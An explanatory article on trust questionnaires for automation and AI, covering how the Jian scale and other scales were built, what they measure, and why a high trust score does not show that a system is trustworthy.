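# Trust questionnaires for automation and AI: what they measure, why they were built for evaluation, and why a high score does not show trustworthiness

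## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A trust questionnaire is a short list of statements about a machine, such as "I can trust the system", which people rate on a numbered scale. Researchers average the ratings and treat the result as a measure of trust. They have studied trust in automated systems this way since the 1980s and now use many of the same questionnaires for artificial intelligence (AI). *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire.

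At many US airports, officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) check identities with a unit called CAT-2, which photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the one on the passport or driving licence. If the match fails, an officer checks the traveller's identity manually. Suppose the officers at one airport fill in a trust questionnaire about the unit and give it an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The score would show that the officers trust the unit, but their manager could not conclude from it that the system is sound.

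They have shown something about the officers. They may also have shown something about the unit, depending on how the officers formed their opinion. Working that out requires separating some ideas that people conflate in everyday speech.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The officer at the checkpoint is vulnerable because she will have to answer for any impostor she waves through. If nothing could go wrong there, her expectation that the unit would help her would not count as trust under this definition.

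Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude. Earlier writers had defined it as a belief, a willingness to act or the act itself, and the most cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, made it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See put these in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Defining trust as behaviour would mean counting the effects of workload, shortage of time and everything else that affects behaviour as trust. Some researchers still prefer the 1995 wording, including Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. The disagreement matters little when interpreting a questionnaire score, since both definitions treat trust as a property of the user.

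Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of those who run it, that would justify relying on it for a given task. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude, that trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, and that both can differ from one task to the next.

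Trustworthiness depends on the task, and the airport arrangement looks fairly trustworthy for matching faces but much less so for looking after documents. *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports a government test in which identity checks took 23 seconds on average and matching succeeded for 98% of Black volunteers, the lowest rate for any group. MeriTalk puts the rate for white volunteers above 99%. The Washington Times (2025), citing an oversight board's staff report, says this kind of one-to-one matching lets the wrong person through fewer than once in 100,000 travellers and wrongly rejects fewer than one in 100. In September 2026, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* (Kimery, 2026) reported an inspector general's audit of TSA's checkpoint technology, which found that a vendor could extract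 travellers' passport and licence images without the agency's knowledge.

How accurate a system must be to count as trustworthy also depends on who is judging it. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice might reasonably call a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85% accuracy, because it beats what the novice could do alone, while an expert would want 95%.

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of how trustworthy a system is. Nobody can inspect trustworthiness directly, so people work from cues, which Schlicker and colleagues take to mean any piece of evidence about the system, from a published error rate to the look of the screen. For the estimate to be accurate, relevant cues must be available, and the person must notice them and weigh them sensibly. The officer had many cues about speed and failed matches but none about the vendor's access to the images. If she rated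 the system's integrity highly before the audit came out, she may have reasoned well from the cues she had and still been wrong, which Schlicker and colleagues would call a justified but inaccurate assessment.

Reliance, finally, is what the person does: accepting the unit's match without a second look, say, or comparing the photograph herself.

Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. If a software update makes the unit worse at telling siblings apart, its trustworthiness falls, but nobody at the checkpoint thinks, feels or does anything differently until an error comes to light. An officer might instead read the published figures and revise her estimate of wrongful rejections from one in 500 to one in 150. The unit has not changed, and if one in 150 still seems good enough for the job, her trust and her way of working need not change either. Her trust can also change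 while her estimate stays the same. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, so a week of news about forged passports might leave her uneasy about an error rate she was happy with before, though she goes on following procedure. And when the queue doubles, she may stop checking faces herself even though her opinion of the unit has not changed.

The last of these distinctions has the most evidence. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. They also cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. In other experiments, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then used the automated ones less. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people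 may also have to rely on a system they think poorly of. For example, an officer whose supervisor forbids manual checks has to rely on the system even if they don't trust it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds, adapted from earlier research on trust between people. Performance is what the system does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to achieve the user's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people use it as intended. Purpose is awkward to apply to machines, because between people it means something like goodwill, and automation has no intentions. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that users tend to attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated.

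People can tell the three kinds apart, at least partly. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a pasteurization plant and rated their trust on a separate scale for each kind. Changes in the plant's performance showed up most in the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault showed up most in the process ratings.

But those participants could see the plant go wrong. The airport officer sees only part of the unit's performance. When the unit wrongly rejects a traveller, the case comes to her, and she compares the faces and finds that he is who he claims to be. A wrongful acceptance looks the same on her screen as a correct one. The rate of wrongful acceptances, the more dangerous error, could therefore rise for years without giving her a reason to lower her opinion of the unit. She knows almost nothing about its process and knows its purpose only from her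 training.

People fill such gaps by inference. According to Lee and See, users infer how a system works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. An officer who has watched thousands of quick, correct matches might well suppose that the people behind the unit are careful with the images too. Other influences on trust have even less to do with the system's merits. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an author raised trust.

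### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but other researchers, including Scharowski and colleagues, argue that distrust is a separate attitude with its own emotions, so "undertrust" is the safer term.

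Both kinds of mismatch do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also require good resolution, which means that trust changes substantially when capability changes. If officers give a 6 to a good unit and a 5.8 to a bad one, their trust has poor resolution, even if one of those scores is about right.

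Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, and the manager has measured only trust. Her figure of 6.2 is compatible with overtrust, undertrust or a perfect match, depending on facts about the unit that she has not collected. The review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AI research, where questionnaires or reliance behaviour alone leave the system's actual trustworthiness uncertain. Test results would help her a great deal, but she could not simply subtract one number from the other. Schlicker and colleagues object that it is unclear how a degree of trust could correspond to a characteristic like accuracy. A trust score of 6.2 out of 7 and a matching rate of 98% have no common unit that would show whether the trust is too high.

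### How researchers judge a questionnaire

None of this makes the questionnaire a bad one. Researchers have well-established tests of quality, and a trust questionnaire may pass them all.

Researchers use questionnaires because they cannot observe trust directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe trust as a latent variable, meaning one that researchers have to infer, here from the answers to several items. An item is a single statement or question with a rating scale. The most widely used trust questionnaire, the Jian scale, has twelve items. Several items are better than one because the effects of each item's wording tend to average out, provided that the items concern the same thing.

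Internal consistency is the extent to which answers to the items go together, and the usual index of it is Cronbach's alpha. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, give a formula that amounts to

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_k}{V_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

for a questionnaire with $k$ items. $V_1$ is the variance of the answers to the first item (how much people differ on it), $V_2$ that of the second and so on, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the total score. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, the fraction equals 1 and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the total varies much more than that, the fraction shrinks and alpha climbs towards 1.

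If four items each have variance 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, their total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. Adding eight more items of the same quality raises the variance of the total to 78 and alpha to 0.92, although no item is any better. Boateng and colleagues (2018) report in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* that researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.70 and prefer 0.80 or more. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) warn in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that when alpha is above 0.90, some items may be repeating the same question in different words.

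A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has twelve items in two groups of six, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and zero between the groups. Alpha for the whole questionnaire is 0.82, although the two groups are unrelated.

To catch this, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between all the items. Each item gets a loading on each factor, which measures how closely answers to the item follow that factor. Boateng and colleagues recommend keeping items that load at 0.40 or above. For the stapled questionnaire, the analysis would return two unnamed factors of six items each. A researcher reads the items in a group, decides that they are about trust, and should then check that the same groups appear in a fresh sample.

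Whether "trust" is the right name is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats this as the main criterion for any measure. Part of the evidence is convergent validity, which means that scores correlate with other measures of the same thing. Officers who score high on one trust questionnaire should score high on another. Predictive validity means that scores agree with a later result that should follow. If trust guides reliance, the officers with the highest scores this month should overrule the unit least often next month.

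A trust questionnaire can produce excellent statistics even when the officers are wrong about the machine. Suppose the software update was worse, so that the unit now accepts one impostor in every ten, and no officer has found out. The officers' answers to different items still correlate, so alpha is as high as ever. The items still form one factor, and the scores still agree with those from a rival questionnaire. The scores also still predict which officers will overrule the unit, and therefore which will let the most impostors through.

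Published figures show that alpha in particular depends little on the system being rated. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* reports an alpha between 0.87 and 0.92 for a trust scale tested in an experiment where participants screened luggage with a fictitious automated weapon detector. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, got 0.94 from the Jian scale when participants rated a system they knew only from a written description.

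One kind of test does involve the system itself. Researchers can give the questionnaire to groups that ought to differ and check whether their scores do, which Boateng and colleagues call differentiation between known groups. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants watch interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them. If a scale's scores separate the two, they reflect a real difference. But the experimenters knew beforehand which AI was which and made the difference visible to participants. The airport manager does not know beforehand whether the system is trustworthy and cannot assume that the people answering the questionnaire can see whether it is.

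## How the most used questionnaire was made and what it measures

The Jian scale came out of a project for the US Air Force. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes the studies behind it. Three of the four authors published a journal article under the same title in 2000, which is the version later papers cite. According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers use the Jian scale more often than any other self-report measure of trust in automation, except questions they write themselves.

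Several trust questionnaires already existed in 1998, each based on its author's theory. In one theory, trust grew in stages from predictability to dependability to faith, while another listed seven ingredients of trust, including robustness and usefulness. Jian and colleagues wanted to begin with what people mean by the word "trust". They also doubted earlier researchers' assumptions that distrust is simply the opposite of trust and that trust in a machine is the same sort of thing as trust in a person. They doubted the first assumption because they took their method from a study of sitting, and they understood comfort and discomfort to be different things, not two ends of one scale.

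### From words to statements

The researchers started with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, chosen because they presumably had a good grasp of word meanings. The students wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. They then marked each word on a list drawn from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated. The researchers added words from the students' descriptions. They dropped words that most of the students thought irrelevant, and words like "assertion", which some students linked to trust and others to distrust. But they kept every word that had appeared in an earlier trust questionnaire, so "familiarity" stayed on the list even though the students had rated it as unrelated to trust. This left 96 words.

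Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust, on a seven-point scale. Each person rated the words for either trust or distrust, and for only one context: in general, between people, or in automated systems. This made six groups of about 20 raters. The five words rated closest to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". The lists for trust between people and trust in general were much the same, and the researchers concluded that people do not have a separate concept of trust for machines.

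The researchers kept 30 words, half close to trust and half far from it, and showed all 435 possible pairs to 30 new people, who rated each pair from "totally different" to "almost the same". One pair, under a heading about trust between people and automated systems, was "love" and "sneaky". Ten people rated the pairs for each kind of trust, so the questionnaire about machines is based on ten people's judgements of which words are alike.

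"Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems" argued that ten people were enough because the average ratings had almost stopped changing by the time the tenth was added. This check is weaker than it looks because the tenth person has only a tenth of the weight in the average. The changes would shrink even if people went on disagreeing as much as before.

The researchers first tried a factor analysis of the 120 people's ratings, which gave eight factors for trust in machines, but they found these hard to interpret. Two words can be equally close to trust without being similar to each other, so the researchers turned to the 435 word pairs and used cluster analysis. This method starts with every word in its own group and merges the most similar groups step by step. Early steps have many small groups, and later steps have a few large ones. The researchers chose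 a step with about as many groups as the factor analysis had suggested. This gave them twelve groups, and they wrote one statement for each.

| | Statement | Words in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | cheat, phony, misleading, betray, falsity, lie, deception |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action or outputs | distrust, suspicion, mistrust |
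| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel |
| 6 | I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance |
| 7 | The system provides security | security |
| 8 | The system has integrity | integrity, honor |
| 9 | The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity |
| 10 | The system is reliable | love, friendship, trustworthy, reliability, promise, honesty |
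| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some statements are only loosely related to the words they were based on. The words behind "The system is reliable" include "love" and "friendship", while "I can trust the system" is based only on "entrust", because "trustworthy" was grouped with "reliability".

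The reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction object particularly to this last step. Participants rated words, but the questionnaire consists of statements, and the authors did not report how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether anyone tried out the statements. The reviewers found that the scale met six of their 13 criteria. It lacks, among other things, a definition of trust, a figure for reliability and any test of validity.

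They also point out that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the tree captioned as trust between people, which would be a mistake in a questionnaire about machines. It is more likely that the captions were swapped. Jian and colleagues write that "fidelity" was paired with "loyalty" for machines but stood alone for people, yet the pair appears in the tree captioned as trust between people.

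No participant in the three studies rated a machine. The paper calls the scale "proposed" and says that it concerns automated systems in general, not one that the participants had used. To validate it, the paper recommends having people work with an automated system while its quality changes, recording what they do, and giving them the questionnaire as they go. When the system gets worse, people should rely on it less and their ratings should fall. This test is demanding because it compares the scores with both behaviour and a known change in the machine. The paper suggests that the scale might help to predict joint performance, meaning how well the person and the system do the task together, but only after it has been validated.

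Later users have sometimes dropped the condition. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a paper on an automated aid for spotting undersea threats, cites the word studies as "experiments validating the measure".

### What the statements cover

Under the form's instructions, people rate their "feeling of trust" or their "impression of the system", and the statements mix the two. Seven concern perceived trustworthiness, describing the system as deceptive, underhanded, harmful, secure, honourable, dependable or reliable. Four describe the user's attitude (suspicious, wary, confident, able to trust), which is closer to trust itself. The statement about familiarity concerns neither, since an officer can know a bad unit very well. Kohn and colleagues also class the scale as a measure of both trust and perceived trustworthiness.

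The mixture affects what a change in the score means. Suppose the airport officer reads new test results and raises her ratings for "dependable" and "reliable" from 4 to 6, but feels the same as before. Her average rises by a third of a point, and a researcher would report that her trust had increased.

The moral vocabulary can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to trust. To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the five negative items, by subtracting each answer from 8, and then average all twelve. An officer might mark 1 for "deceptive" and for "underhanded" because she thinks a camera is incapable of scheming. After reversal, each 1 becomes a 7. If she marks the midpoint, 4, on everything else, her average is 4.5, and the extra half point comes entirely from two items she thought did not apply. The wording is less strange for a chatbot, which can tell people things that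 are false.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

A single average makes sense only if distrust is the low end of trust. The 1998 report gives no scoring rule, but it does conclude that trust and distrust are opposites. Most of the later argument about the scale concerns this conclusion.

Their evidence came from average ratings of how close each of the 96 words was to trust and to distrust. The two sets of averages correlated at −0.95 for automated systems, −0.95 for trust between people and −0.96 for trust in general, so words rated close to trust were almost always rated far from distrust. Since 0.95² is about 0.90, they reasoned that anything else could explain at most 10% of the variation, and that a separate questionnaire for distrust was unnecessary.

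But this correlation was calculated across words. One group of people rated the words for trust and a different group rated them for distrust, so it can't show whether a person who trusts a machine more also distrusts it less. It shows that "trust" and "distrust" are opposites in English. "Pleasant" and "unpleasant" are also opposites, but a swimmer in a cold sea may well call the experience both. Averaging over about 20 raters also removes most of the disagreement between individuals, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

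If people can be confident and suspicious at once, a single score will hide it. Take two users. User A marks 5 on all seven trust items and 4 on all five distrust items. User B marks 1 on every distrust item, 3 on six of the trust items and 2 on the seventh. With the distrust items reversed, their scores are

$$\text{A: }\frac{7 \times 5 + 5 \times (8-4)}{12} = \frac{55}{12} \approx 4.58$$

$$\text{B: }\frac{6 \times 3 + 2 + 5 \times (8-1)}{12} = \frac{55}{12} \approx 4.58$$

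A is fairly confident and also suspicious, and B is neither. If the researcher scores the two sets of items separately, A gets 5.0 for trust and 4.0 for distrust, while B gets about 2.9 and 1.0. At the airport, A could be an officer who has seen years of good matches and has just read the audit about passport images. B could be a recruit on his first morning. A manager who saw only the combined score could not tell them apart, although A may know about a problem and B has not yet formed an opinion.

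Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, were the first to try to validate the scale with people who were using a system. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the questionnaire after each of three trials. The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified beforehand reproduces the correlations in the data. Two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted better than a single factor or two unrelated factors. The familiarity item had a loading of only 0.34, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

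Wright and colleagues analysed 503 questionnaires completed by 91 participants in six US Army experiments with an autonomous agent that helped them find targets. They did not fix the number of factors in advance and again found two. With the distrust items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when each person counted only once, so they were related but far from identical. The researchers had first discarded questionnaires as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. This rule removes careless responses, but it also removes some from people who were both trusting and suspicious, so it may make the two factors look more closely related than they are.

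Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, found the same split into two factors among 310 adults in China and confirmed it with another 508. They still scored the questionnaire as one average of twelve items.

In the largest test, by Scharowski and colleagues, 1,485 participants each watched a video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked and the other failed. The working vehicle drove safely through a city, while the failing one approached a crossing and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, such as by saying that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

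The researchers compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model on three standard indices of fit. RMSEA and SRMR measure how far a model is from the data, so they should be low. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, so it should be high.

| Index | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
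| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A one-factor model fails on all three fit indices. A two-factor model fits much better, but its RMSEA is still well above the desired value, so it does not fully explain the answers. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so they shared about half their variance, compared with 90% in the word ratings.

Both scores differed clearly between the good and bad systems. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the bad one 2.00 and 4.81. The good vehicle averaged 4.10 and 2.90, and the bad one 2.06 and 4.95. A combined score would also have worked here. With distrust reversed, it averages about 5.0 for the good chatbot and 2.5 for the bad one. When a system is plainly good or bad, trust and distrust move in opposite directions, so combining them into a single score loses little information.

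Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the first five items into a distrust score and the other seven into a trust score, without reversing any items or calculating an overall score. They treat distrust as a separate attitude, following writers such as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as calm and distrust as full of negative emotion. Their data fit this view to some extent. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and at −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, its correlations should be the same size as those for trust, with the signs reversed.

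The paper acknowledges a more mundane explanation, that people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the statements are about. In the Jian scale, the five distrust items come first and are all unfavourable to the system, while the trust items are all favourable. Wording, order and meaning therefore change at the same point in the list, and factor analysis cannot separate them. Some people also tend to mark high numbers on everything, which would raise trust and distrust scores together and weaken the negative correlation between them. This habit would also push all four correlations with feelings upwards, and in both pairs the positive correlation is larger than the negative one. The emotional evidence therefore doesn't rule out the more mundane explanation.

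The paper's examples of what a second dimension would add are not equally convincing. A person meeting a chatbot for the first time, like User B, has no grounds for either trust or distrust, and this is a good reason to keep the scores apart. The example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references is weaker, because her attitude to each task could lie on a single scale from distrust to trust. She looks ambivalent because the items mention only "the system", so she has to decide which task they are about.

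Whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust is still an open question. Keeping separate scores makes sense either way, because they can be combined later but can't be recovered from a combined score. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If it did, that would be better evidence that distrust is separate than any factor analysis of the same twelve statements.

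Scoring trust and distrust separately leaves fewer items in each score, so chance affects each one more. A second analysis by Wright and colleagues is an example. Twenty people worked with four versions of a target-finding agent. On the combined score, they trusted the version that left them to fill in its missing reasoning significantly less than two of the others. When trust and distrust were scored separately, the drop in trust from the best-rated version was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change significantly.

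The authors still favour treating trust and distrust as separate, partly because people's estimates of the agent's reliability correlated significantly with their trust in all four versions but with their distrust in only one. With only twenty people, though, a real correlation can easily fail to reach significance.

Practice remains mixed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, for instance, used a single twelve-item average in 2025.

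### Positive bias and altered wording

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale itself skews answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it in its original form. This bias matters less in an experiment that compares two conditions, because it should affect both about equally, than in a workplace where someone reads one average on its own. The airport manager, for example, could not assume that a score above 4 means her officers are more favourable than not.

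Many researchers use altered versions of the scale instead of the original. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines these versions and warns that changing the components of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers alter the questionnaires they borrow in more than half of publications on trust in AI.

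Researchers who adapt the questionnaire usually replace the noun "system". The study of undersea threats put the name of its target-cueing system into the items. *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people respond to pointing gestures, used "arm" because some people in a pilot test who had watched a human hand thought that "the system" meant the stage set. The researchers knew of advice against changing the items, but they could hardly keep a word that participants were misreading. They also had people rate their agreement with each statement instead of using the original scale, which runs from "not at all" to "extremely".

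*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) went much further, using the name "Trust in Automation Scale" for ten items that are all about an explanation of an AI's output. It leaves out the statements about confidence, security and integrity, and adds one that the explanation "works without mistakes". A person could rate an explanation highly because it is clear, even if she considers the system hopeless, so these scores are not comparable with scores for a system.

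Even changing one noun in the questionnaire may change the scores, because what people call a technology affects how they judge it. The same chatbot might get a different average score if the questionnaire calls it "the AI" instead of "the system". Researchers could test for this by checking each altered version before they use it, but according to Scharowski and colleagues they rarely do.

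## What the other main questionnaires ask

Researchers have plenty of alternatives to the Jian scale. Kohn and colleagues counted 30 scales in 2021, along with many single questions. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reviewed 173 experiments with automation, robots and computers and found 62 questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers had put together their own questionnaire, and about a quarter measured trust with only one or two questions.

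All these studies report a level of "trust", but some of their questions are about how the user feels about the system, some are about what the user believes about it, and others are about what the user intends to do with it.

### Feelings, beliefs and intentions

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) illustrates the difference well because its 19 items are so varied. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, by the George Mason University reviewers who assessed the Jian scale, lists them all. Eight items concern perceived trustworthiness. Six of these are beliefs about how well the system works, such as "The system works reliably", and two are beliefs about the people behind it, including "The developers take my well-being seriously". Three other items, such as "I trust the system", express the user's own attitude.

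Of the other eight items, three cover whether the user could understand what the system was doing, three cover automated systems in general, and two cover the user's experience of similar systems. An airport officer might agree that "Automated systems generally work well" and still think her own unit is bad.

Körber defines trust as an attitude of being "willing to be vulnerable" to the system's actions, but none of the 19 items is about what the user intends to do. The reviewers found that the questionnaire met eight of their 13 criteria and concluded that the final items do not capture trust as he defined it.

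Other questionnaires do cover intentions. Razin and Feigh found a factor for intention to use the system in 12 of 25 questionnaires that had several factors and adequate statistics. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a 2026 scale for health advice written by AI, and criticizes existing questionnaires for measuring how trustworthy a system seems rather than whether the user is willing to follow a specific piece of advice.

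Trust in a system and the intention to use it are related but not interchangeable. Razin and Feigh pooled seven studies and found that general trust correlated with intention at 0.63. This is strong, but it leaves more than half of the variation in intention unexplained, which they attribute to influences like workload and perceived risk.

### Questionnaires for automation

Madsen and Gregor published their Human-Computer Trust questionnaire in 2000, the same year as the journal article on the Jian scale. It has 25 items, five each on the system's reliability, its technical competence, how understandable it is, the user's faith in it and the user's personal attachment to it. According to Aalto University's summary, *Human Computer trust*, the emotional parts were the strongest indicators of trust.

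Later researchers disagree about how good the questionnaire is. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, report an alpha above 0.94 and say it has construct validity. Razin and Feigh are more sceptical. Madsen and Gregor tested it on only 75 people, three for each item, and their factor analysis produced five groups of items that did not match the five they had planned. They also gave no figures for the finding about emotion. Both accounts of the statistics can be true, because a questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items do not group clearly.

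Chancey and colleagues used three of the five parts, 15 items in total, to measure trust in a system's performance, process and purpose, the three kinds of information that Lee and See described. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), 88 people did a simulated flight task while a second system gave them signals, some of them false alarms. Among people facing high risk, ratings of purpose helped explain how errors affected whether they responded to a signal, and ratings of process helped explain how errors affected whether they refrained from acting when it gave no signal. Averaging all 15 items would have hidden this difference.

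But the labels do not fit the items very well. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (Cui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares three questionnaires presented as following Lee and See, and each measures something different under "purpose". For Chancey and colleagues, it is faith that the system will cope with new situations. For Körber, it is the developers' intentions. For Chien and colleagues (2014), it is the user's knowledge of what the system is supposed to do. An officer who knows exactly what her unit is for, expects it to cope with next year's passports and distrusts the vendor would score high on purpose in two of these questionnaires and low in Körber's.

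TOAST, which researchers developed for the US military, has nine items. Four cover how well the user understands the system, five cover how well the system performs, and none cover its motives. The developers thought that older questionnaires attributed intentions to simple machines, and that operators disliked answering them. Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested TOAST in 2020 on separate samples of civilians and people affiliated with the military, and scores on both sets of items predicted scores on related measures.

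The 2020 article uses the name "Trust in Automated Systems Test", while *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) uses "Trust of Automated Systems Test", which matches the initials TOAST. Both names are easy to confuse with the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, another name for the Jian scale.

Like the Jian scale's item on familiarity, TOAST's items on understanding do not measure a favourable attitude, so TOAST's two scores are more informative when kept separate.

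The Human-Computer Trust Scale (2019) has nine items on the risk of harm from using a system, the system's competence, and its benevolence (whether it seems to have good intentions). Its developers tested it in two studies, with 118 and 183 people. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire has a similar name but is a separate scale. The OECD's *Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS)*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, recommends the 2019 scale for any stage of a product's life, whereas most of the other questionnaires are meant for people who have already used the system.

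*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a trust scale for explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its outputs. None of the scale's eight items is about explanations. They cover whether the system works well, is predictable, is reliable, is safe to rely on, is fast and does better than a person, whether the user likes it for making decisions, and whether the user is wary of it. The 1,485-person test of good and bad AI found problems with the Jian scale but supported the quality of this one.

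Hoffman and colleagues have a separate questionnaire for how satisfying an explanation is. One item is about whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. This comes closer to measuring calibration than any item about trust, but it records only whether users believe they can judge when to trust the system.

Studies do not always report trust scale scores in the same form. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for drawing diagrams of business processes, converted the answers to a percentage, which makes a trust score look like an accuracy rate.

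### What the scales for generative AI add

Most of the scales published in 2025 and 2026 concern AI that produces language, especially chatbots. Their developers argue that older questionnaires treat trust as a judgement about a tool and neglect people's feelings towards something that talks to them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this case for their Human-AI Trust Scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They drew on earlier questionnaires and interviews, surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to find the factors, and checked the result with another 1,426. The scale has four factors: emotional trust, competence, benevolence and integrity (as a single factor), and perceived risk.

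De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, introduced a shorter scale, the Trust-In-LLMs Index, and tested it with 1,000 people in the United States. Its six items are divided between reasoned and emotional trust. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*, from 2026, covers only feelings. It cites studies in which people's emotional responses to AI predicted trust and acceptance better than their judgements of its usefulness.

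Questions about feelings are less new than these papers suggest. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire had items about attachment 25 years earlier, and Razin and Feigh found a factor for emotional response in 11 of the 25 questionnaires they examined. The Human-Computer Trust Scale already included perceived risk.

The more original additions have a narrower focus. TAIGHA is about a single piece of advice, which suits a chatbot that may answer one question well and the next badly. Larasati and colleagues wrote 16 items for people without expert knowledge, with AI that predicts cancer and other health risks as the example. They found no earlier questionnaire designed for such users.

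The Trust-In-LLMs Index introduces a comparison with people. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which language models tried to persuade people, used a longer version that includes "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people." Another item in that version combines general trust in the models' results with the statement "the final word is always mine", and agreeing with it counts as high trust. But a user who checks everything might agree strongly because of the second half, and her caution would then raise her trust score.

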